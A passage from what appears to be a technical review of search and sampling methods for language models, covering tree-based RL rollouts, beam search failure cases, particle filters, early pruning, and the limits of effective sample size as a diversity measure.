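Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also uses trees, but to see how much a step mattered by comparing the outcomes of two branches that fork just before it. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), this use of search is still largely unexplored, and the few existing methods mostly fork at tokens where the model was uncertain.

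TreeRL begins with complete responses, finds the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, and writes new endings from those points. In its main setting, it writes six responses, forks each at two points and adds two endings per fork. This gives 30 responses for about as much computation as 16 independent ones. TreeRL keeps all of them, and wrong responses lower the estimated value of the steps that led to them. Training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model this way gave an average accuracy of 44.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 41.6% with independent responses. TreeRL also trained on more responses per prompt, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

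Token uncertainty can be high when the outcome is settled and only the phrasing is open, and it can be very low at a wrong step. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) therefore chooses forks by changes in the predicted answer. At up to 16 line breaks in a finished response, the program inserts a phrase such as "So the final answer is" and records the probabilities of the next token. It forks just before the step that changed these probabilities most. On one competition problem, repeated sampling showed how the chance of a correct answer rose and fell along the response. Ten forks chosen by this method captured 3.6 times as much of that change as ten chosen by token uncertainty. Six of the token-uncertainty forks fell where success was already certain.

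The model OLMo-3-7B scored 2.9 points higher on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition when belief shift was used to place the forks during training than with the best alternative. The belief score decides only where to fork, and credit comes from checked answers, so a wrong belief wastes a fork but doesn't delete a good branch.

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration*, delete branches that are too similar to their parents. Their program extends each branch with its most likely token and opens a new branch for any alternative that is nearly as likely. After a fixed number of tokens, it compares each new branch with its parent and removes it if the recent text is nearly the same, as may happen when the only difference is "calculate" for "compute". Once there are enough branches, ordinary sampling finishes them. Because branches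 are removed for similarity rather than quality, the program can keep one that a reward model would score badly and delete a promising one.

With this method, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained using a standard algorithm solved 28.4% of mathematics problems on the first attempt, up from 24.1%. The share it solved at least once in eight attempts barely changed, from 51.3% to 51.9%.

### Beam search can fail with perfect scores

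The failures described so far come from wrong or noisy scores. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) construct examples where beam search fails even though the score of every prefix is exactly right.

Take responses that are strings of 20 bits, and a base model that chooses each bit by a fair coin flip. The reward is:

- 1 if the first bit is 0 and the last ten bits are all 0
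- $2^{-9}$, or about 0.002, if the first bit is 1
- 0 otherwise

Each prefix is scored by its true value, which is the average final reward over all the ways the base model might continue. A prefix that begins with 1 has a value of $2^{-9}$ because it earns that reward whatever follows. A prefix that begins with 0 earns a reward of 1 only if ten coin flips after step ten all come up 0, so its value is $2^{-10}$ throughout the first ten steps. During those steps, every prefix beginning with 1 therefore scores twice as high as every prefix beginning with 0. By step ten, 512 prefixes begin with 1, enough to fill a beam of width 512. Beam search then has no prefixes left that could lead to the reward of 1, and it returns a response worth about 0.002.

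Sampling from the target does far better. The target used by Rohatgi and colleagues weights each response's base probability by its reward, which puts a third of the probability on responses with reward 1. A program can sample from it exactly by choosing each bit with probability proportional to the bit's base probability times the value of the resulting prefix. The program starts with 0 in a third of runs. In the second half it always chooses 0, because a single 1 would make the value zero. The best of ten such runs earns the full reward 98% of the time.

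Beam search fails here because it scores each prefix by the average reward of its completions rather than the highest reward reachable from it. An average can rank a prefix with a guaranteed small reward above one with a rare large reward. That ranking makes sense if the base model will write the rest unaided, but a search should find the best continuation it can. Beam search would succeed here with any width if it used the highest reachable reward as the score. That maximum is much harder to learn than the average, which developers can estimate by finishing a prefix many times and recording the rewards.

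A variant uses the reward-tilted target. Responses that begin with 1 now earn 0.5, and $\beta$ is about 0.08. Beam search settles for 0.5 unless its width exceeds 512, while the target's average reward is about 0.67. For strings of 40 bits, with $\beta$ reduced to match, the width would have to exceed 524,288. A small enough $\beta$ removes the problem, because $\exp(r/\beta)$ then makes the best continuation dominate the average. The examples are artificial, and Rohatgi and colleagues note that in other cases beam search beats sampling. They do show that a better reward model would not by itself make beam search safe. (The same paper proposes an algorithm that can go back and erase text, a kind of rejuvenation move.)

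### How far the analogy with particle filters holds

Beam search, TreeBoN and REBASE all copy partial responses that score well, as a particle filter does. Their finished responses therefore share beginnings, so 16 of them contain less independent information than 16 separate attempts. Early scoring errors can also do lasting harm. These parts of particle filter theory apply to any search that prunes.

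The results about how fast lineages merge depend on random draws, so they do not apply directly to beam search, which always keeps the same branches given the same scores. All 16 of its solutions can share the same first step by the second selection, whereas 16 equally weighted particles take nearly 30 rounds of random resampling on average to descend from a single ancestor.

Beam search also has no target distribution. Widening the beam brings the search closer to whatever the reward model scores highest, so extra computation can make it better at finding the reward model's mistakes. A particle filter with more particles instead better approximates the reward-tilted target, which includes mediocre responses in their proper proportion.

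Monte Carlo tree search also differs from particle filters in that it keeps the whole tree and uses an exploration bonus to return to rarely visited branches. However, the number of visits to a branch reflects the search rule and the budget, and does not estimate the branch's probability under a target distribution. *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, a tree method for diffusion models that reuses earlier runs, is an exception because it samples from a reward-tilted target.

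Most tree methods also lack weights to correct for selection. In a particle filter, each particle's expected number of copies matches its weight, so the population still represents the target distribution after resampling. A tree that adds 15 endings to one beginning and none to another counts the first beginning 16 times and the second once. TreeRL divides the credit for a shared step by the square root of the number of responses that contain it because this worked better in practice, but the correction is not exact.

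Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) do use weights in *OPTS-TTPO*. Each branch divides its weight equally among its continuations, so three endings of one beginning count a third each. They prove that this gives the same averages as ordinary sampling if the program chooses where to branch without information about what follows. They also measured how much the training signal from a tree differed from that of independent responses. Without weights, the relative error rose from 0.125 with no branching to 0.488 with 15 extra endings, but with weights it stayed near 0.125.

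Search is useful because it uses earlier results to choose what to extend, but this violates the condition for the proof. Suppose half of all endings to a partial response succeed, and the program writes a second ending only when the first one fails. Half the time, the first ending succeeds and the average is 1. Otherwise, the average of the two endings is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0. The expected average is therefore 0.625, although the true success rate is 0.5. Weighting the endings equally cannot remove this error, because the decision to add an ending depended on the outcome of the first.

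Lu and colleagues propose a search that adds endings where the first attempt fell furthest below expectation. They accept some bias to find more of the rare successes. Across four Qwen3 models, training on these trees raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points compared with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

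## Do guided searches over responses narrow too early?

A guided search narrows too early when it deletes every partial response that could still have ended well. This happens often when small language models work on mathematics problems. It explains more than three quarters of the failures in the one set of experiments below that traced failed searches step by step. Keeping more partial responses usually helps on these problems, though by less than the headline figures suggest. There is hardly any evidence about open-ended writing or about the models of 2026.

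### Random draws against fixed pruning

Puri and colleagues argued for particle filters because a random draw can keep a good beginning that beam search would discard after one bad score. They give a real example in which the reward model scored the first step of a correct solution below the first step of a wrong one.

To compare the methods, they gave each one 32 generations per problem and the same scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. These are the percentages of MATH500 problems solved:

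| Model writing the solutions | Best-of-N | Beam search | Separate subtrees | Particle filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 67.8 | 76.2 | 76.6 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 81.8 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 82.6 | 86.9 | 84.6 | 87.7 |

The particle filter came first every time, but its lead over the next best method was only 0.8 to 2.7 points. The smallest lead was four problems out of 500.

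The paper's headline claim is that particle filtering scales 4 to 16 times better than deterministic search. This sounds much larger than the gap in accuracy because it compares the budgets needed to reach the same accuracy. The separate-subtree method needed 32 generations to match a particle filter with 8 on Llama-3.2-1B, and 128 to match 8 on Llama-3.1-8B. These ratios grow quickly when accuracy is levelling off, because a method that trails by a point or two may need several times the budget to catch up.

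The particle filter solved more problems, but these results don't show why. In the 4-to-16 comparison, the other method, Diverse Verifier Tree Search, already protects separate beginnings from one another. If early collapse were the whole problem, this search should have done better than ordinary beam search, but it did so for only one of the three models in the table. The methods also differ in how many continuations they give to a good fragment, and the comparison doesn't include a count of the correct beginnings each one deleted.

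### Particle filters narrow early too

Giannone and colleagues, including four of Puri's co-authors, then found the same fault in the particle filter itself. They found that process rewards from two reward models overrated partial solutions, and the weaker model was further off. They also tracked the weights over the first 50 steps on problems from the AIME competition. In the plain particle filter, the weights quickly became uneven, while the few lines of working written so far still revealed little about the final answer.

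Overrating alone would not cause this. In Giannone's algorithm, a particle's weight is proportional to its process reward, which lies between 0 and 1. If all 16 fragments scored between 0.8 and 1, the ESS would stay above 15. The weights become uneven only when the scorer also gives many fragments very low scores. Other implementations are more sensitive. Ahmadi and colleagues build weights from the log-odds of the score. If the weight is the odds themselves, a fragment scoring 0.99 gets 11 times the weight of one scoring 0.90, compared with 1.1 times in Giannone's version. Slight overconfidence near the top of the scale can then determine which fragments survive.

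Giannone and colleagues also found that success on AIME 2025 rose with ESS. Differences in problem difficulty could produce this correlation even if diversity had no effect. On an easy problem, most partial solutions are sound, so they get similar scores and the ESS stays high, and the final answer is likely to be right however the program resamples. On a hard problem, a few partial solutions may score well while most score badly, which lowers both the ESS and the chance of success. Testing whether more even weights cause more success would require changing the weights while keeping the problems the same.

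### Flattening the weights

Their intervention, Entropic Particle Filtering, does this. It acts when the ESS is at or below half its maximum, and only in the first half of the steps. It then computes a temperature $\tau_t$ and uses it to flatten the weights before resampling:

$$\tau_t = \frac{N}{\mathrm{ESS}_t}\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right), \qquad w_i \propto s_i^{1/\tau_t}$$

Here $s_i$ is the process reward of particle $i$, $t$ is the current step, and $T$ is the total number of steps. A temperature of 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and a higher temperature brings them closer together.

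Suppose four fragments score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first has 75% of the weight and the ESS is 1.7, below the threshold of 2, so the method flattens the weights, and it does this more strongly early in the response. A tenth of the way through, the temperature is 2.1, which lowers the first fragment's share to 49% and raises each of the others from 8% to 17%. Halfway through, the same scores give a temperature of about 1.2, and the first fragment keeps 69%.

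The temperature never falls below 1 under these settings. Whenever the method acts, $N/\mathrm{ESS}_t$ is at least 2 and $1 - t/T$ is at least one half, so their product is at least 1. Without the two limits, the formula would approach zero near the end of the response and make the selection greedier. (The published algorithm also imposes a minimum of 1 directly.)

In an optional second part, the program writes a trial next step for each fragment, scores it, multiplies the fragment's weight by that score, and throws the trial step away. A fragment that looks good but leads to a poor next step can then lose weight before it is copied. This takes extra computation, but only when the ESS is low, which happened in about 10 to 12% of steps.

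The flattening changed the search as intended. The weights stayed more even, and the finished responses differed more in vocabulary and meaning. The average process reward was lower than in the plain filter for the first 50 or 60 steps and higher later, as one would expect if the plain filter had been narrowing to openings that scored well only at first.

### How much it helped

The first results cover four mathematics benchmarks, with a random subset of 128 problems from each. They show the percentage solved:

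| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-1.5B: plain filter | Qwen2.5-1.5B: flattened | Qwen2.5-7B: plain filter | Qwen2.5-7B: flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.8 | 93.8 | 96.2 | 95.8 |
| MATH500 | 60.2 | 66.4 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| DeepMath | 22.7 | 25.0 | 34.4 | 35.9 |
| Omni-MATH | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.9 |

With 128 problems, each problem is worth 0.8 points. The largest gain, on MATH500 with the smaller model, is eight problems. The other five gains are one to three problems each, and the loss on GSM8K is less than one problem.

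The totals don't show how many problems each method solved that the other missed, so it's unclear how convincing a difference of eight problems is. If the flattened filter solved eight problems that the plain one missed and lost none, luck would be an unlikely explanation. If it gained 12 and lost 4, two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about 8% of the time. Giannone and colleagues repeated the comparison over three runs and got almost the same averages, 60.3% and 66.3%, with reported margins of about 1.5 points. Those margins can't account for the choice of problems, because a different random 128 would typically move each figure by about 4 points, though part of that movement would cancel because both methods face the same problems. Subsets of this size are big enough to detect a large effect but too small to distinguish a gain of one point from no gain, so the GSM8K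 result isn't evidence of harm either.

The AIME results are more informative because they cover five budgets, from 2 to 32 particles. With two particles, the ESS can't fall below 1, which is half its maximum, so the flattening essentially never happens. Any difference at this budget must come from luck or from some other difference between the methods. The two filters still differed by up to 5 points in individual comparisons, which is a useful measure of the noise.

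Averaged over the four models and two years of AIME problems, the change from plain to flattened was:

| Particles | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy (points) | −1 | 0 | +4 | +4 | +5 |

So the gain appears only where the method can act. This pattern is better evidence that early narrowing does harm than the correlation with ESS is. It also contradicts the paper's statement that the advantage is greatest with small budgets and shrinks as particles are added.

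The gains vary widely around the average. With 32 particles, Qwen2.5-7B gained 13 points on AIME 2025 and none on AIME 2024. Relative gains make small improvements look bigger, and the abstract reports improvements of up to 50%. Averaged over budgets, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 4.5% to 7.3% on AIME 2025, which is a relative gain of over 60% but less than one extra problem out of 30.

Looking one step ahead raised the flattened filter's average by 0.6 to 2.2 points with two Qwen3 models. It helped much more in one case, Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME 2024, where 8 particles with the look-ahead did about as well as 32 without it.

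Longer responses should benefit more from flattening, since they go through more rounds of resampling. One comparison is consistent with this. On AIME 2025, with responses limited to about 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B scored 20.0% with the plain filter and 18.9% with the flattened one. With a limit of about 12,000 tokens, it scored 26.6% with the plain filter and 38.9% with the flattened one. At the longer limit, the plain filter did slightly worse than best-of-N, which doesn't prune and scored 28.8%.

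The flattening may not have produced these gains alone, because the filters differ in two other ways. In the published algorithms, the plain filter uses multinomial resampling, while Entropic Particle Filtering uses systematic resampling, which deletes fewer particles by chance. Entropic Particle Filtering also took 37% more time per problem than the plain filter with 32 particles on AIME 2024, so the two did not use equal computation even with the same number of particles.

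Ahmadi and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment in October 2026. They kept the model, the scores and the final selection rule fixed, and changed only how the program deletes and copies particles, so that low-weight fragments survived more often. They measured accuracy and oracle coverage, the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct. In tests on mathematics and code with two diffusion language models, coverage rose by 1.8 to 25.6 points in all 12 settings, and accuracy rose in 11.

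The accuracy gains were much less certain. The 95% interval included zero for six of the 12, compared with only one for coverage. Most of the large gains came when the model's own confidence supplied the weights. When a process reward model supplied them, which is closer to what alignment pipelines do, the four changes in accuracy were +1.2, +0.4, +0.9 and −1.0 points. Keeping more partial responses reliably put more correct answers into the population, but that doesn't help much if the program then picks a wrong one.

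### Search against repeated sampling

The comparisons so far are between guided searches. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared guided search with writing many complete solutions and deleting none. They used beam search with two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and two scorers. One scorer predicts whether a partial solution will reach the right answer, and the other is a process reward model trained on labelled steps. The measure was again oracle coverage.

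With a single finished solution, search was well ahead. On GSM8K, search guided by the process reward model led repeated sampling by more than 20 points. The lead had gone by 16 solutions, and at 32 search was about 5 points behind. On MATH, a set of competition problems, search guided by the outcome predictor fell behind after only four solutions. The next table gives the lead of search over repeated sampling, in points of coverage, for DeepSeekMath on MATH problems of rising difficulty:

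| Difficulty | Outcome predictor, 1 solution | Outcome predictor, 32 solutions | Process reward, 1 solution | Process reward, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

Search did worse despite using more computation. It generated eight candidates at every step for each partial solution it kept, so a search that finished with 32 solutions had generated 256 candidates per step. Part of its early lead must come from these extra candidates. At 32 solutions they no longer made up for the pruning, and the loss was largest on the harder problems, where people most want to use search.

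The outcome-guided search was further behind on unfamiliar problems. At 32 solutions, it was 32.8 points behind on the hardest level when the training data left that level out, compared with 23.9 points when the training data included it.

Yu and colleagues then examined why searches that generated 64 candidates per step and kept eight had failed. They sampled endings for each candidate, 4 for GSM8K and 16 for MATH, and called the candidate valid if any ending reached the right answer. Some searches failed because the model generated no valid candidate at some step. But in 77 to 89% of failures, depending on the model and benchmark, there were valid candidates at some step and the search discarded all of them.

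This is the most direct evidence of early narrowing. The labels have errors in both directions, since a flawed solution can reach the right number by chance, and a candidate that succeeds 5% of the time will fail in all 16 endings nearly half the time. The figures are also shares of the failures, not of all problems. Even so, selection caused far more failures than generation did in every setting they traced. The failures clustered at steps where valid candidates were rare, and generating more candidates barely helped because it also gave the scorer more wrong ones to overrate.

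They also tried drawing candidates at random, with probabilities that rose with the score, instead of keeping the top eight. This increased the share of selection steps that kept at least one valid candidate by 1.6 to 2 points on GSM8K, 2.8 to 6.1 on MATH and up to 11.8 on unfamiliar problems. On MATH, the most random setting did best. If scores lie between 0 and 1, that setting nearly ignores them, making the top candidate at most 1.1 times as likely as the bottom one to be drawn first.

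However, they measured this at single selection steps and did not rerun whole searches. A random choice may keep one valid candidate and seven bad ones, and the valid one then has to survive every later step. The experiment supports Puri and colleagues' argument for random draws, but it doesn't show how many more problems a random search would solve.

The two papers' results on guided search seem to conflict mostly because they use different measures. Puri and colleagues found guided search far ahead of best-of-N with 32 generations. Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 sampled solutions is right, but best-of-N must also pick out that solution using a reward model, which may score a wrong one higher. A search can therefore narrow too early and still return the right answer more often than best-of-N. The scorers also differed, since Yu and colleagues trained their process reward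 models on a public dataset that they describe as noisy, while Puri and colleagues used the best of several scorers they tried.

The right measure depends on what the developer does with the responses. If a program can check answers, as with formal proofs or code that comes with tests, coverage matters most and pruning is a serious drawback. A search that prunes may still help a chatbot that must return one answer.

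### Open-ended tasks and larger models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. The tests outside these fields also use questions with definite answers. Puri and colleagues tried questions about company finances and chemistry, using Llama-3.1-8B and the same mathematics scorer. The particle filter answered 70.3% of 150 finance questions correctly, against 68.7% for the next best method, a majority vote. That lead is only two or three questions. On 325 chemistry questions, the particle filter scored 84.2%, against 80.9% for best-of-N.

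*Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) provides one of the few measurements on open-ended text. It steers a text diffusion model with a toxicity score and measures variety as the share of two-word sequences in the responses that are distinct. That share was 0.71 for a standard particle method and 0.74 for best-of-N, so resampling reduced variety only slightly. The paper reports no strong collapse and attributes this to the fresh randomness the diffusion model adds at every step. The result may not carry over to a model that writes from left to right, because such a model can't revise its opening in this way. The share of distinct word pairs is also a weak measure of whether responses take different approaches, since two responses can make the same argument in different words.

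For ordinary chatbot requests, the TreeBoN experiments described earlier recorded which answer GPT-4 preferred, but not whether the search had discarded a better opening.

The models that wrote the responses in the mathematics and code experiments were also small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and none dates from 2026. It's hard to guess how a stronger model would change the results. It would produce valid candidates more often on any given problem, and Yu and colleagues found that search fails mostly where valid candidates are rare. In the tests by Puri and colleagues, the gaps between methods were also smaller for the stronger models. But developers give stronger models harder problems and let them write much longer responses, which means more rounds of selection.

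Nobody has counted the good openings that searches delete in open-ended writing, partly because they are hard to identify. Yu and colleagues could label a partial solution valid because a program can finish it 16 times and check the answers. If the request is for a letter of condolence, no program can tell whether a deleted opening would have led to a better letter, and using the reward model that deleted it to judge would be circular. People or a separate reward model could compare finished versions of the deleted openings with the letter the search returned, but none of these studies did so.

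## What does effective sample size measure, and what does it miss?

Particle methods usually monitor effective sample size (ESS) because the program can compute it from the weights it already has, whereas counting the good openings that a search has deleted requires someone to judge which openings were good. ESS measures how evenly the weight is spread across the responses, but not whether they differ from one another or whether whole kinds of response are missing.

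### Where the formula comes from

Suppose a developer wants the average of some quantity over the target distribution, such as the length of a response or whether it is correct. The estimate from N weighted responses is $\sum_i w_i h_i$, where $h_i$ is the value for response $i$ and the weights sum to one. If the weights are fixed and the values are independent with the same variance $\sigma^2$, then

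$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i w_i h_i\Big) = \sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2$$

A plain average of $n$ independent draws from the target has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The two variances are equal when

$$n = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \mathrm{ESS}$$

Effective sample size (ESS) is the number of independent, unweighted draws that would give an average as precise as the weighted one. For four responses with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the squared weights add up to 0.365, and the ESS is the reciprocal of that sum, 2.74.

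In importance sampling the weights are not fixed, because a response's weight and its value both depend on what the response contains. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, reconstruct the fuller derivation, which goes back to a 1992 report by the statistician Augustine Kong. It begins with the true ratio between the variance of direct sampling and that of weighted sampling. Nobody can compute this ratio in most real problems, so the derivation approximates it:

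$$\mathrm{ESS} = N\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\text{direct}]}{\mathrm{Var}[\text{weighted}]} \approx \frac{N}{1 + \mathrm{Var}(W)}$$

Here $W$ is the weight, scaled to average 1. Estimating its variance from the sample gives the usual formula.

The effective sample size formula ignores the bias of a weighted average, which can be large in small samples. It also drops a term that is small only if a response's weight is nearly unrelated to how far its value lies from the average. Finally, it assumes that responses are independent draws from one proposal distribution, which is no longer true in a particle filter once a particle has been copied. Elvira and colleagues conclude that the formula is hard to defend even as a reasonable approximation, although thousands of publications use it.

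The effective sample size (ESS) formula gives the same number whatever the developer wants to know. Suppose 1% of responses under the target are harmful, and a developer uses a proposal that produces harmful responses half the time. Harmful responses then get a weight of 0.02 and harmless ones 1.98, so the ESS of 100 responses is about 51. But the batch contains about 50 harmful responses, and sampling directly from the target would take about 5,000 draws to find as many. For studying what harmful responses look like, the batch is far more useful than 51 direct draws.

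### Resampling below half

Most particle filters resample only when the ESS falls below a threshold, usually half the population. By the approximation above, this happens when the standard deviation of the weights exceeds their mean. The four responses in the example have an ESS of 2.74, which is above 2, so the program would not resample them. In a population of 16 where 15 particles have equal weights, the remaining one must hold about 30% of the total weight before the program resamples.

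The resampling threshold is a convention that balances losing lineages against keeping uneven weights. A developer might reasonably set it lower for text than for tracking, because a deleted opening usually can't be recovered.

### One family of diversity indices

ESS is one of several ways to turn a list of weights into an effective number of particles. Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, show that the common ones belong to a single family:

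$$D_\alpha = \Big(\sum_i w_i^\alpha\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Ecologists call these Hill numbers and use them to count the effective number of species in a habitat. Their logarithms are the Rényi entropies of information theory. The order $\alpha$ sets how much the small weights matter:

| Order | Name | Value for weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05 | Value for three equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plain count | 4 | 3 |
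| 1 (as a limit) | Exponential of entropy | 3.13 | 3 |
| 2 | ESS | 2.74 | 3 |
| Infinity (as a limit) | One divided by the largest weight | 2 | 3 |

The four unequal responses are more diverse than the three equal ones by the plain count and by entropy, but less diverse by ESS and by the largest weight. Both rankings are valid, so a developer should look at low orders if the worry is losing rare responses and at high orders if the worry is that a single response dominates.

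ESS is also the average number of pairs of particles one must draw, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, to get a pair that contains the same particle twice. In two settings that Martino and Elvira simulated, orders above 2 came closer than ESS to the true ratio of variances. Higher orders never give larger values, so ESS somewhat overestimated the ratio in those settings.

The choice of order can reverse the verdict on real text. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, repeatedly fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on its own output and applied these indices to the words it wrote, with each word's share of the text as its weight. After nine rounds, a sample of 13,000 words contained 24% fewer distinct words than at the start. The order-2 index, which has the same formula as ESS, nearly doubled. (Srivastava reports its logarithm, called collision entropy, which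 rose by 0.91 bits.)

The count fell because the model lost rare words, and the order-2 index rose because the model used the most common words less. The share of "the" fell from 4.9% to 1.8%. The ten most common words, all function words such as "the", accounted for the entire rise. When Srivastava excluded the 50 most common words, every index fell.

Whether an index rose or fell depended on the sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common when raised. The order-2 index fell when the model trained on text sampled at temperatures below about 0.96, but the number of distinct words fell at temperatures below about 1.04. At the ordinary temperature of 1.00, the order-2 index rose while the number of distinct words fell, so a developer who logged only one of them could report either growing or shrinking variety from the same run.

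No order reliably showed whether the model had become worse. In the run at temperature 1.00, perplexity on a held-out Jane Austen novel (a measure of how badly the model predicts the text) rose to 3.8 times its starting value. When Srivastava fine-tuned the model on human writing instead, the number of distinct words again fell, by about a third, and the most common word again became less dominant, but perplexity improved by 40%. Srivastava recommends reporting several orders together with a separate measure of quality.

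### Copies and ancestry

Every index in the family depends on the weights alone. Martino and Elvira require any useful version of ESS to double when each particle appears twice at half its original weight. This requirement makes sense if the added particles are new samples, but not if they are copies.

Resampling adds copies of this kind. Ahmadi and colleagues prove a result they call ESS-blindness. After multinomial resampling, the ESS always equals N because every particle has the same weight, but lineages still disappear. A lineage's chance of surviving is given by the survival formula for single particles, with the lineage's total weight in place of the particle's. If the four responses in the example come from four lineages, an average of 2.4 lineages survive, while the ESS rises from 2.74 to its maximum of 4. In 7% of cases, all four particles are copies of one response, and the ESS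 is still 4.

A program that uses only the ESS to decide when to resample therefore can't distinguish a population with 16 lineages from one with a single lineage left. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that any set of weights is compatible with any number of lineages, so no other formula based only on weights would help. With little extra computation, the program can track lineages by giving each particle a label at the start, copying the label along with the text, and counting how many different labels remain.

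### Shared beginnings

Copies stop being identical once the language model adds new text, but they still share an opening. The derivation of ESS assumed independent values, and without that assumption the variance also depends on how the responses are correlated. If $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the values of responses $i$ and $j$, the equivalent number of independent draws becomes

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j \rho_{ij}}$$

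Each response has a correlation of 1 with itself, so if different responses are uncorrelated, this is the ordinary ESS.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish worked out the case of equal weights and equal groups. Interviewing three people in the same household gives less information than interviewing three strangers, because members of a household tend to resemble one another. If groups have $m$ members and any two members have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average grows by a factor that Kish called the design effect:

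$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Suppose a tree has 12 equally weighted finished responses in four groups of three, and the responses in each group share a beginning. If the correlation within groups is 0.5 and the groups are independent, the design effect is 2. The 12 responses then carry about as much information as 6 independent ones, although an ESS computed from their weights would be 12.

Adding more endings to the same opening soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.5, 16 responses from one opening have an effective sample size of 1.9, and adding more endings can never raise it above 2. A developer can usually get more information from the same budget by starting new openings.

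The correlation between responses that share an opening depends on what is being measured. Two endings of the same flawed proof will probably both be wrong, so their correctness is strongly correlated, but their lengths may be almost unrelated. A developer can estimate the correlation for a prompt by generating several endings for each of several independent openings, then comparing the variation among endings that share an opening with the variation between openings. The design effect applies to averages, not to comparisons between endings that share an opening. When a developer wants to know which of two next steps is better, a shared opening helps because its effect on both endings cancels out.

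### Different words, same meaning

Responses can also duplicate one another without sharing an ancestor. As Martino and Elvira point out, the weights contain no information about where the samples lie, so two particles with similar weights may be almost identical or far apart. The weights can all be nearly equal because the samples cover the target well or because they all lie close together. Sixteen independently written letters may give the same advice in different words and still have an ESS of 16.

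A program can correct for this by grouping responses that mean the same thing, summing the weights in each group and applying the ESS formula to the sums. If the two heaviest of the four example responses mean the same thing, the weights become 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and the ESS falls from 2.74 to 1.50. Grouping is equivalent to setting the correlation in the correlation formula to 1 within groups and 0 between them.

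The accuracy of the count depends on how the responses are grouped. Grouping mathematical solutions by their final answer is easy, but it merges different methods that reach the same answer and separates solutions that use the same method if one contains a slip. Grouping open-ended responses usually requires another model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. If that model treats a polite refusal and a blunt one as different, the count will overstate the variety of a population made up entirely of refusals.

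### Kinds of response that are missing

The ESS can be near its maximum even when the samples miss most of the target. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) demonstrates this with a target made of eight well-separated clusters. The sampler reproduced one cluster exactly and never visited the other seven. Across several runs, the ESS was between 0.979 and 0.996 of its maximum, although the sampler missed 87% of the target's probability.

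Inside the one cluster that the sampler covered, the proposal had the same shape as the target, so all the weights were nearly equal. The clusters it missed produced no samples and so no weights. Xu proves that if the proposal matches the target's shape within the region it covers, up to an error of $\delta$ in the log-probabilities, the ESS is at least $e^{-4\delta}$ of its maximum in a large sample. The bound doesn't depend on how much of the target lies outside that region, so an error of 0.05 guarantees an ESS of at least about 82% of its maximum whether the sampler misses 1% of the target or 99%.

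The same thing can happen by chance in a small batch of text. In the earlier example, where blunt answers make up half the target but only a fifth of the proposal's output, a typical batch of ten has an ESS of 6.4. About 11% of batches contain no blunt answers. All ten weights are then equal, so the ESS is 10, higher than that of a typical batch even though half the target is missing.

ESS does fall when a sampler produces every kind of response but in the wrong proportions, because some kinds then need larger weights than others. This is why the typical batch has an ESS of only 6.4. Xu therefore distinguishes a lack of coverage, which ESS can't detect, from misallocated weight, which it can.

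Xu's check looks for missing clusters directly. It starts searches from many scattered points, climbs from each to the nearest peak of the target, and tests whether the sampler ever visits that peak. This requires a smooth target whose slope and curvature a program can compute, so the check can't be used on text without changes. The principle still applies to text, because finding one example of a missing kind of response is much easier than building a sampler that produces that kind in the right proportion.

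### ESS in training

Developers also report an ESS during reinforcement learning, but there it measures something else. Training systems often generate responses on some processors while updating the model on others. This saves time, but by the time a response is used for training, the model that generated it may be several updates old. The trainer corrects for this by weighting each response by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older one.

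These weights do not include the reward. Their ESS measures how far the current model has moved from the one that generated the data, and therefore how many responses effectively contribute to the next update. Because ESS does not measure variety, it can be high for a batch of near-identical responses and low for a varied batch from an older version of the model.

*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a fall in this ESS gives early warning of failed training. The 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B was trained on competition mathematics with responses up to ten updates old. The ESS fell first. Then the model being trained moved abruptly away from the one writing the responses, and its accuracy dropped sharply. This happens because the variance of an update is roughly inversely proportional to the ESS, provided the weights are largely unrelated to the size of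 each response's contribution. When the ESS collapses, one or two responses determine the whole update.

Their method shrinks the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each update, when the ESS falls:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta \sqrt{\frac{\text{ESS ratio now}}{\text{ESS ratio with fresh data}}}$$

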